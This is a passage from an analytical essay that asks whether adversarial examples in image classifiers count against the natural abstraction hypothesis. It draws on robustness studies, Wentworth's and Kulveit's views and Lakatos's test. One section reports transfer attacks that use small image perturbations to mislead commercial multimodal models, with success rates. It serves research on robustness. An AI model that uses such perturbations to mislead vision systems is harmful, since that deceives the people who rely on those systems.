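Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as accuracy under attack rose. In the most robust networks, a few classes with especially low dimensions produced samples that people could recognise. One of these networks, with 71% accuracy under attack, produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer from classes with dimensions between 80 and 140. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

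Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension explains adversarial examples, because a set that fills nearly all of image space comes close to every picture. In their simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to such a set drops from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises from very low to 3,072. But a perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture has a squared length of at most about 3, so high dimension alone doesn't bring the set close enough for the usual attack.

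The sampling method also accounts for part of the correlation. Random noise varies about equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples are still almost pure noise and their dimension stays near 3,072. The measure therefore partly reflects how little the noise has to change before the network becomes confident, and we would expect networks that need less change to be more fragile.

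These numbers don't contradict the claim that concepts are low-dimensional. A detector that labels a picture "bright" whenever its average pixel value is above 0.6 represents a single number, but the pictures it accepts vary in all 3,072 directions. Similarly, a network could have a very simple concept of a cat while accepting a huge variety of noise as cats.

The 18 networks differed in robustness largely because researchers had trained them against attacks in different ways, so comparing them does not test whether general capability helps. The CLIP results are closer to a test, because CLIP learned from a far wider range of pictures and text than a CIFAR-10 classifier. The gap is still about as large.

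### Would a better predictor drop the fragile patterns?

If fragile patterns often led to wrong answers on ordinary pictures, a better predictor could gain accuracy by dropping them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among the 50,000 unaltered pictures in ImageNet's validation set. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones of the same architecture and counted the pictures that only one of the two classified correctly. The table shows their results for networks trained to resist changes of up to 1/255. The last column is the difference between the previous two, which is how much more accurate the ordinary network is than the adversarially trained one.

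| Architecture | Accuracy, ordinary training | Only the adversarially trained network right | Only the ordinary network right | Gain from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 6.3 points |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 4.5% | 8.6% | 4.1 points |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 3.8 points |
| Vision transformer B/32 | 75.9% | 3.7% | 13.0% | 9.4 points |
| Vision transformer B/16 | 81.1% | 3.1% | 10.9% | 7.8 points |

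Fragile patterns seem to mislead networks on some ordinary pictures, but they help on two to four times as many. A predictor that ignored them would lose accuracy, so it would do better to learn when to rely on them. Always choosing the better of the two ResNet-50s for each picture would score 4.5 points higher than using the ordinary one alone.

Discarding fine detail indiscriminately can introduce many errors. In another ResNet-50 comparison, a filter that removes fine detail corrected the ordinary network on 31.8% (about 680) of the 2,140 pictures that only the robust network had got right. But it also made the ordinary network wrong on about 15% (about 4,900) of the 33,071 pictures that both networks had got right.

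Many of the 2,140 errors may be borderline cases. Any two networks disagree on some pictures, and almost any change to the pictures will correct some errors in a group selected for being wrong. Cropping 2% from the pictures moved 738 out of this group and 873 new ones in. The groups for different architectures also overlapped little. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail of these pictures onto others, the wrong label carried over only 0.17% of the time. The errors therefore don't seem to come from a fixed set of misleading patterns that a better network could learn to ignore.

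The last column of the table gives the excuse more support. Within each family of architectures, the gain from ordinary training is smaller in the more accurate networks. If it fell to zero, a network could stop using fragile patterns without losing accuracy. But the adversarially trained networks improve with capacity too, as Christiano expected, and that alone could narrow the gap. The gain also depends on the size of the changes a network is trained to resist. With a ResNet-50, ordinary training gains 12.3 points over training to resist changes of up to 4/255. At these levels of capability, training that rewards only accuracy still favors using the fragile patterns.

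### General-purpose models

Accuracy on ImageNet measures skill at one task, and a network can improve it by using the patterns in dispute. Similarly, KataGo plays Go far better than any person but still misjudges rings of stones. Limited general capability is a more plausible excuse. A system that has to describe scenes, answer questions about them and reason about what will happen next has more use for the concept of a dog than a system that only chooses among labels.

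Multimodal language models, which take in both pictures and text, can now discuss almost anything in a photograph. Most receive the picture through an image encoder. Several groups have tested commercial models with small perturbations designed to make a model describe something from a different picture.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), such attacks succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so the newer model was no harder to mislead. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reported an attack that misled commercial models more often than earlier methods did. There is also evidence that models are improving. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the small GPT-5 models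 more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models, though its attacks altered the text as well as the picture.

These results can't be combined into a trend, because the attacks differ and attackers keep improving their methods. But all the attacks used perturbations computed on other networks, so general-purpose models still share some fragile patterns with those networks. They do so despite being far more capable than the classifiers in which Ilyas and colleagues found shared patterns like these.

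A defender can reply that most of the general capability is in the language model, while the image encoder is still in the valley. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives this some support by comparing encoders. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, a model scored 75.5 on unaltered pictures and 0 in the hardest test at 8/255. With the best adversarially trained encoder, it scored 72.4 and 37.6. The encoder makes a large difference, and a capable language model evidently can't recover the information a fooled encoder loses. But the improvement came from adversarial training, so it supports Christiano's prediction rather than the excuse of limited capability.

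Success rates at a fixed limit on perturbation size don't measure the smallest perturbation that would work. To test whether limited capability excuses the reliance, researchers would have to attack successive generations of general-purpose models directly, measure how the smallest successful perturbation changes, and ask people what the altered pictures look like. For commercial models, only the companies that hold the weights can run that test or let others run it.

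## Do these excuses make the hypothesis unfalsifiable?

If a general-purpose model with varied data and a demanding objective were still easy to fool, a defender of the hypothesis could look for another difference between the model and a person. If that search never ended, no network could count against the hypothesis. Wentworth has named results that would count against it, and his conditions allow fewer exceptions than the three excuses require. But some of his terms are vague, and whether adversarial examples can test the hypothesis depends on how we interpret those terms.

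### How conditions can empty the hypothesis

*Abstractions are not Natural* asks when two systems' failure to share an abstraction would refute the hypothesis. Perhaps a system with a colour camera will form the concept "blue" and one with a black-and-white camera won't, but a defender will blame the camera. The defender will likewise blame the environment when someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one, and the brain when a tarantula can't grasp what Bulgaria is even after lectures on Bulgarian history.

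The post's example about goals is more careful because it changes only the goal. A program plays a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels, flipping one pixel at a time. With no limit on its length, the program could store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, but a short program needs categories. A program that scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half will probably learn the categories "top half" and "bottom half". One that scores points for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle will probably learn "edge" and "middle" instead. Both programs get the same information about the grid and have the same length limit, but they use different abstractions.

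Once a defender adds all these conditions, the hypothesis becomes the claim that systems will share abstractions if they have similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals. The post warns that this is close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", on which systems agree if they are identical in every respect. The excuses for fragile classifiers rely on the same conditions. Limited data is a difference in environment, the training objective is a difference in goals, and limited capability is a difference in constraints.

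The wording of the hypothesis also makes it hard to refute. A reader of the 2023 review *Natural Abstractions* noticed that whenever two systems fail to share an abstraction, defenders can reply that the claim only covers "most" systems. The hypothesis is also often stated as a claim that "there exist" natural abstractions, which no number of failures can refute. One commenter on the 2024 post thought that the counting numbers were enough to prove this claim. They may be, but that doesn't tell us whether "dog" is a natural abstraction.

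In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gave a probability of about 10–20% that Yudkowsky is basically right to reject the hypothesis. He evidently thinks it could be false, but a probability doesn't specify which observations should change it. A commenter on the post found the hypothesis too unclear to know what it would mean for it to be true or false.

*Abstractions are not Natural* also suggests remedies. One, from a conversation with the researcher Alex Altair, is to measure how similar two systems' goals are. Small differences in goals might then produce only small differences in abstractions, and large differences in abstractions would require exponentially different goals. That would give "a wide variety of systems" a definite meaning, but someone would first have to define how to measure differences in both goals and abstractions.

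Another commenter proposed putting both programs from the pixel game on the same board. The first program would then have to predict what the second will do, so it would also need the categories "edge" and "middle". This is a good reply because anyone could test it by training the programs separately and then together. It also shows how much the categories a program learns depend on its environment, since a program playing alone doesn't need the other's categories.

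### What Wentworth would accept as a refutation

Wentworth replied in the comments and accepted only some of the post's conditions. He agreed that the systems must interact with mostly the same environment. He said they don't need similar sensors, but he expects that the more their sensors differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. For example, people can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Another commenter noted that deaf-blind people master the same concepts as everyone else, and that some learn to follow speech by touching the speaker's face.

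Wentworth rejected the conditions about constraints and goals. He wrote that a lack of convergence between systems that differ in these respects is "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. He added that the systems' training and goals must reward fairly general-purpose capabilities, and that the systems must achieve them.

His reason is that each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. A fully general system needs nearly all of them, at least when a task calls for them. A weaker or narrower system typically uses a subset, and two such systems will use more similar subsets if their sensors and goals are similar. The hypothesis therefore predicts that even weak systems draw on a common stock of abstractions instead of using endless slight variants.

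When someone asked whether it was impossible to model the world in any other way, Wentworth answered that it was possible but far less efficient. A system could simulate everything at the quantum level, or it might need exponentially more training. It could also use an abstraction that doesn't fit the world, and make mistakes. He argued that reasoning that is both efficient and correct relies on natural abstractions.

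Wentworth's hypothesis would be false if two general-purpose systems with different goals operated in the same world and both reasoned accurately with little computation, yet divided up that world in quite different ways. To test this, someone would have to decide in advance how general a system must be. The standard could be the range of tasks the system performs well, but not whether it has human concepts, because that would make the claim circular.

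Whether adversarial examples are a problem for the hypothesis also depends on what "correct" covers. A good image classifier takes little compute to run and is right about most ordinary pictures. If that is correct enough, and if its fragile patterns are abstractions rather than just evidence for one, then it reasons correctly and with little compute through abstractions that people don't have, which would count against Wentworth's hypothesis. If "correct" also covers perturbed pictures, the classifier gets them wrong and isn't a counterexample. But the prediction of robustness is then circular, because it applies only to systems that already classify perturbed pictures correctly.

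### What this leaves of the three excuses

The condition about environments supports McDougall's version of the data excuse, because a collection of labelled still photographs is a very different environment from the one people grow up in. It gives much less support to the claim that models just need more photographs of the same kind. If natural abstractions are the easiest ones to learn, a learner should not need enormous amounts of data to settle on them. And in the example of weak and strong features, a good learner relies less on the strong feature as its data increase. A defender can answer that the weak features are only a different way of detecting the same concept. In that case convergence has not failed, and the data excuse is unnecessary.

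The same condition makes agreement between networks harder to interpret. Critics of convergence claims objected in 2026 that networks trained on different datasets may agree mainly because all the data come from people, who built the cameras to record visible light, chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. The networks' agreement may therefore reflect human habits more than the structure of the world. But if their data are very different, a defender can blame any disagreement on the environment. The most informative comparison is therefore between systems that observe the same kinds of things but whose instruments and samples were chosen independently, such as tissue classifiers from hospitals with different scanners.

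Wentworth's reply mostly rules out the excuse about training objectives. If networks failed to converge because they had different objectives, Wentworth would count that as a refutation. A defender can plausibly add that naming ten kinds of object doesn't reward general-purpose capability, but then the excuse is about capability, not the objective. It also applies to networks that learned to fill in missing patches or remove noise from tiny pictures, so a disagreement among those networks would not refute the hypothesis either.

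The reply explicitly allows limited capability as an excuse, but only up to a point. Wentworth expects a narrow system to use a subset of the natural abstractions, which could mean that all its abstractions are natural or only that some are. If only some must be natural, a classifier that has the concept "dog" passes the test, whatever other abstractions it uses. If all of them must be, any other abstraction that the classifier regularly uses is evidence against the hypothesis, however weak the classifier is. Wentworth says he doesn't expect a continuum of abstractions, which suggests the stricter reading. Go programs are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis under that reading, because they seem to have settled on a near-copy of a very simple concept.

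A narrow image classifier is therefore a fair test of the claim about subsets, but not of the claim that highly capable systems use nearly the whole set. Testing the claim about subsets this way is fair only if researchers can distinguish the network's abstractions from the evidence it uses to detect them.

Finding the human concept of a dog in a network would not be a good way to decide between Wentworth and Yudkowsky, because it would be compatible with both views. Commenting on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected more mismatch with human concepts for those tied to action, and the most for those that depend on the system's own workings, such as "easy to understand". An animal's species seems closer to the electron end of this range.

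An excuse that protects the hypothesis from unfavourable results also weakens the support it gets from favourable ones. In the earlier illustration, robustness had a probability of 30% if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false, so a fragile classifier multiplied the odds of the hypothesis by 0.7/0.9 and a robust one tripled them. Now suppose there is an even chance that classifiers are too narrow for the hypothesis to apply, in which case robustness has a probability of 10% whether or not the hypothesis is true. The probability of robustness if the hypothesis is true then falls to 20%. A fragile classifier now lowers the odds less, multiplying them by 0.8/0.9, but a robust one only doubles them.

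Defenders have not always been consistent in dismissing evidence from narrow systems. The 2023 review's evidence for natural abstractions includes image generators that represent trees and the chess program AlphaZero, which learned concepts that human players use. AlphaZero is at least as narrow as an image classifier, and if narrow systems are too limited to count against the hypothesis, their successes are weak evidence for it.

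### Lakatos's test

Defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably make some excuses. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that scientists can reasonably protect a theory from a failed prediction by adding an assumption, as long as the new assumption predicts something they can check. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it should be. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune very close to that position. Declaring Uranus an exception would also have protected Newton's theory, but it would have predicted nothing that astronomers could check.

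Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers could check this just as easily, but nobody found the planet. An excuse can therefore be scientifically respectable and still be wrong. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its changes keep predicting new facts and some of those predictions succeed, and degenerating if its changes only explain away failures.

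We can state each excuse for fragile classifiers so that it passes the first part of this test. All three predictions are about networks that were not adversarially trained.

| Excuse | What it predicts | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited data | Networks of the same size and objective rely less on fragile patterns after more varied experience, such as video or pictures from many instruments | The reliance stays the same or grows | Largely untested for imperceptible perturbations |
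| Training objective | Several objectives that don't refer to perturbations make networks about as hard to fool as adversarial training does | Networks stay easy to fool under one such objective after another | Unfavourable: none of four objectives gave more than 3.4% accuracy under attack |
| Limited capability | As systems become more capable, the smallest successful perturbations grow and increasingly change the parts of a picture that people use | The perturbations stop growing or change other parts | Mixed: among ImageNet classifiers they grew but moved away from those parts |

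The excuse about objectives looks most like Vulcan. A defender can still propose a fifth objective, but each failure makes it less likely that the objective is to blame. The capability excuse led to one correct prediction and one incorrect one, though the networks in that study were narrow classifiers. The data excuse is in the best position, mainly because nobody has tested it properly. McDougall's expectation that networks trained on video will rely less on texture is the kind of prediction Lakatos asked for, though texture bias and fragility are different.

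A defender might object that testing the excuses one at a time is unfair, since a network may need rich data, a demanding objective and high capability together. That is reasonable if the defender commits to it before seeing the result. The multimodal models of 2026 come closer to meeting all three conditions than earlier classifiers did, yet small perturbations computed on other networks still mislead them. If the defender blames the image encoder, that is also testable, because models that learn from pictures and text together from the start, without a separately trained encoder, should then be harder to fool than equally capable models that have one.

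None of these failures would directly refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it doesn't imply robustness without added premises. A defender could give up all three excuses and say that the network shares the human concept of a dog but detects it badly. That claim needs its own prediction, for example that a multimodal model that misclassifies a perturbed picture of a dog as a cat should also answer other questions as if the animal were a cat, such as whether it purrs or chases mice. If some answers fit a cat and others fit a dog, we would have less reason to think that a single shared concept lay behind them.

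### Convergence that depends on the learner

In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, proposes an alternative that treats these dependencies as normal. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but evolved similar shapes, because fast swimmers face the same physical constraints in water. The shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same seas but have no backbone, and they look very different from sharks.

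Kulveit expects abstractions to behave in the same way. Different learners converge when they have similar data, pressures and tasks, and when few enough solutions are possible. This convergence can be real and useful but break down when the architecture or training changes. Some pressures are almost universal, since computation always uses physical resources and every learner benefits from compressing its data. Kulveit would therefore expect aliens to discover arithmetic and causes, but to share our concepts like "chair" or "money" mainly if they studied Earth.

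Kulveit uses adversarial examples as a case study, contrasting ordinary classifiers with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution classifier, where attacks made changes that people could understand. For instance, an attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the cloud's white pixels as snow. Kulveit concludes that networks that learn from internet images converge on human-like visual abstractions, but only if their architecture has a constraint like the multi-resolution design.

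The case study is weaker than Kulveit's account suggests, because most of that classifier's robustness disappeared under adapted attacks. The constraint also doesn't seem necessary, since Gaziv and colleagues produced perturbations that changed what people saw by altering a network's training, not its architecture. Their result contradicts Kulveit's specific conclusion but fits the broader claim that convergence depends on the pressures a learner faces. Kulveit also infers from the fragility that the classifier has learned a somewhat different abstraction, but it could have the same abstraction and a different detector.

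Several commenters could not see how the convergent abstraction hypothesis differs from the natural abstraction hypothesis. One argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are nearly universal. Convergent and natural abstractions may be the same thing if learners need to share only those pressures, but if they need to share more, the natural abstraction hypothesis loses the strength that makes it interesting. Another commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compared the issue to flight, arguing that wings evolved several times because physics allows only certain ways of flying, so the convergence and the physical laws are aspects of the same phenomenon.

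The comparison with wings shows that the hypotheses overlap, but they make different predictions for when pressures diverge. Wentworth expects capable systems to keep sharing abstractions even if their goals and constraints are very different, while Kulveit allows that they may share less. The comparison of four training objectives partly supports each view. Robust features carried over to all four, as Wentworth would expect, while fragile ones helped mainly with learning from labels, which looks closer to Kulveit's view that sharing is contingent.

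Another exchange in the comments was about what makes things similar. Colours that are close together in one coordinate system can be far apart in another, so a commenter argued that natural clusters require a natural choice of coordinates, which Kulveit's hypothesis does not need. A reply gave the example of drawing points from two bell-shaped clouds and then smoothly warping the plane until no clusters are visible. The simplest way to describe the points is still that each came from one of two sources, so the concept survives the warping. This defends the concept well, but it doesn't help with perturbations, because warping the plane changes distances.

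Kulveit is right that most evidence for natural abstractions also fits the convergent version, which is a weaker claim. But a claim that convergence depends on something is even harder to refute than Wentworth's, unless its proponents specify which changes will break the convergence. Kulveit's conclusion about resolution specified one such change, and the later attacks on that classifier show why such predictions are worth making.

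### A programme with few tests

In their 2023 review, *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner worried that there had still been no major experiments. Wentworth had started working on the theory more than three years earlier in order to test the hypothesis, and had announced the testing project almost two years earlier. The reviewers also thought that researchers studying the insides of neural networks were already making progress on whether different networks learn the same things, without needing the theory.

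Wentworth answered that he had run fairly simple checks the previous summer on networks trained to read handwritten digits. He said he had a lot of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not necessarily in a form that others could assess. For the details he had not worked out, it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. He wanted to find the right answers quickly rather than build a case to convince outsiders. He also conceded that he had been too confident in treating deterministic constraints as low-dimensional, and that this was arguably not true in general.

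The concession shows that he gives up claims when critics find a problem. His point about measurement is also sound, since an experiment that confuses concepts with detectors could mislead in either direction. But private evidence can't show other people that the hypothesis can fail. Most of the effort still seems to go into theory. An entry in an online survey of AI safety research, also called *Natural Abstractions*, estimates that one to ten people work on the subject full-time, and most of the outputs it lists are theoretical.

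Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that in a few studies of related claims, more powerful models represented things more similarly than weaker ones did. A 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark about happy families, because successful models might all be alike while each unsuccessful one fails in its own way. Wentworth's condition about capability would also lead us to expect this. However, it is unclear how much the similarity scores show. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) describes how a team at the Swiss university re-examined the scores behind a well-known version of the claim and found a more complex picture.

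Looking for human concepts inside networks has a similar problem. In 2024, a commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argued that sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, had provided pretty conclusive evidence for Wentworth. Many of the features seemed to match human concepts. A researcher who was first author on a study applying sparse autoencoders to GPT-4 was more cautious. His team had found a neuron in GPT-2, an earlier language model, that appeared to respond to the word "stop", but most occurrences of the word did not activate it. It turned out to respond to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". Another reply called the results so far weak evidence in either direction.

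The researchers found the mistake by looking at uses of "stop" that did not activate the neuron. If they had looked only at the uses that did, "stop" would have seemed like a good description. Similarly, a network's version of "dog" can match the human one on every ordinary photograph and differ elsewhere, so a test of convergence needs inputs on which the candidate concepts disagree. Attacks on image classifiers can supply many such inputs.
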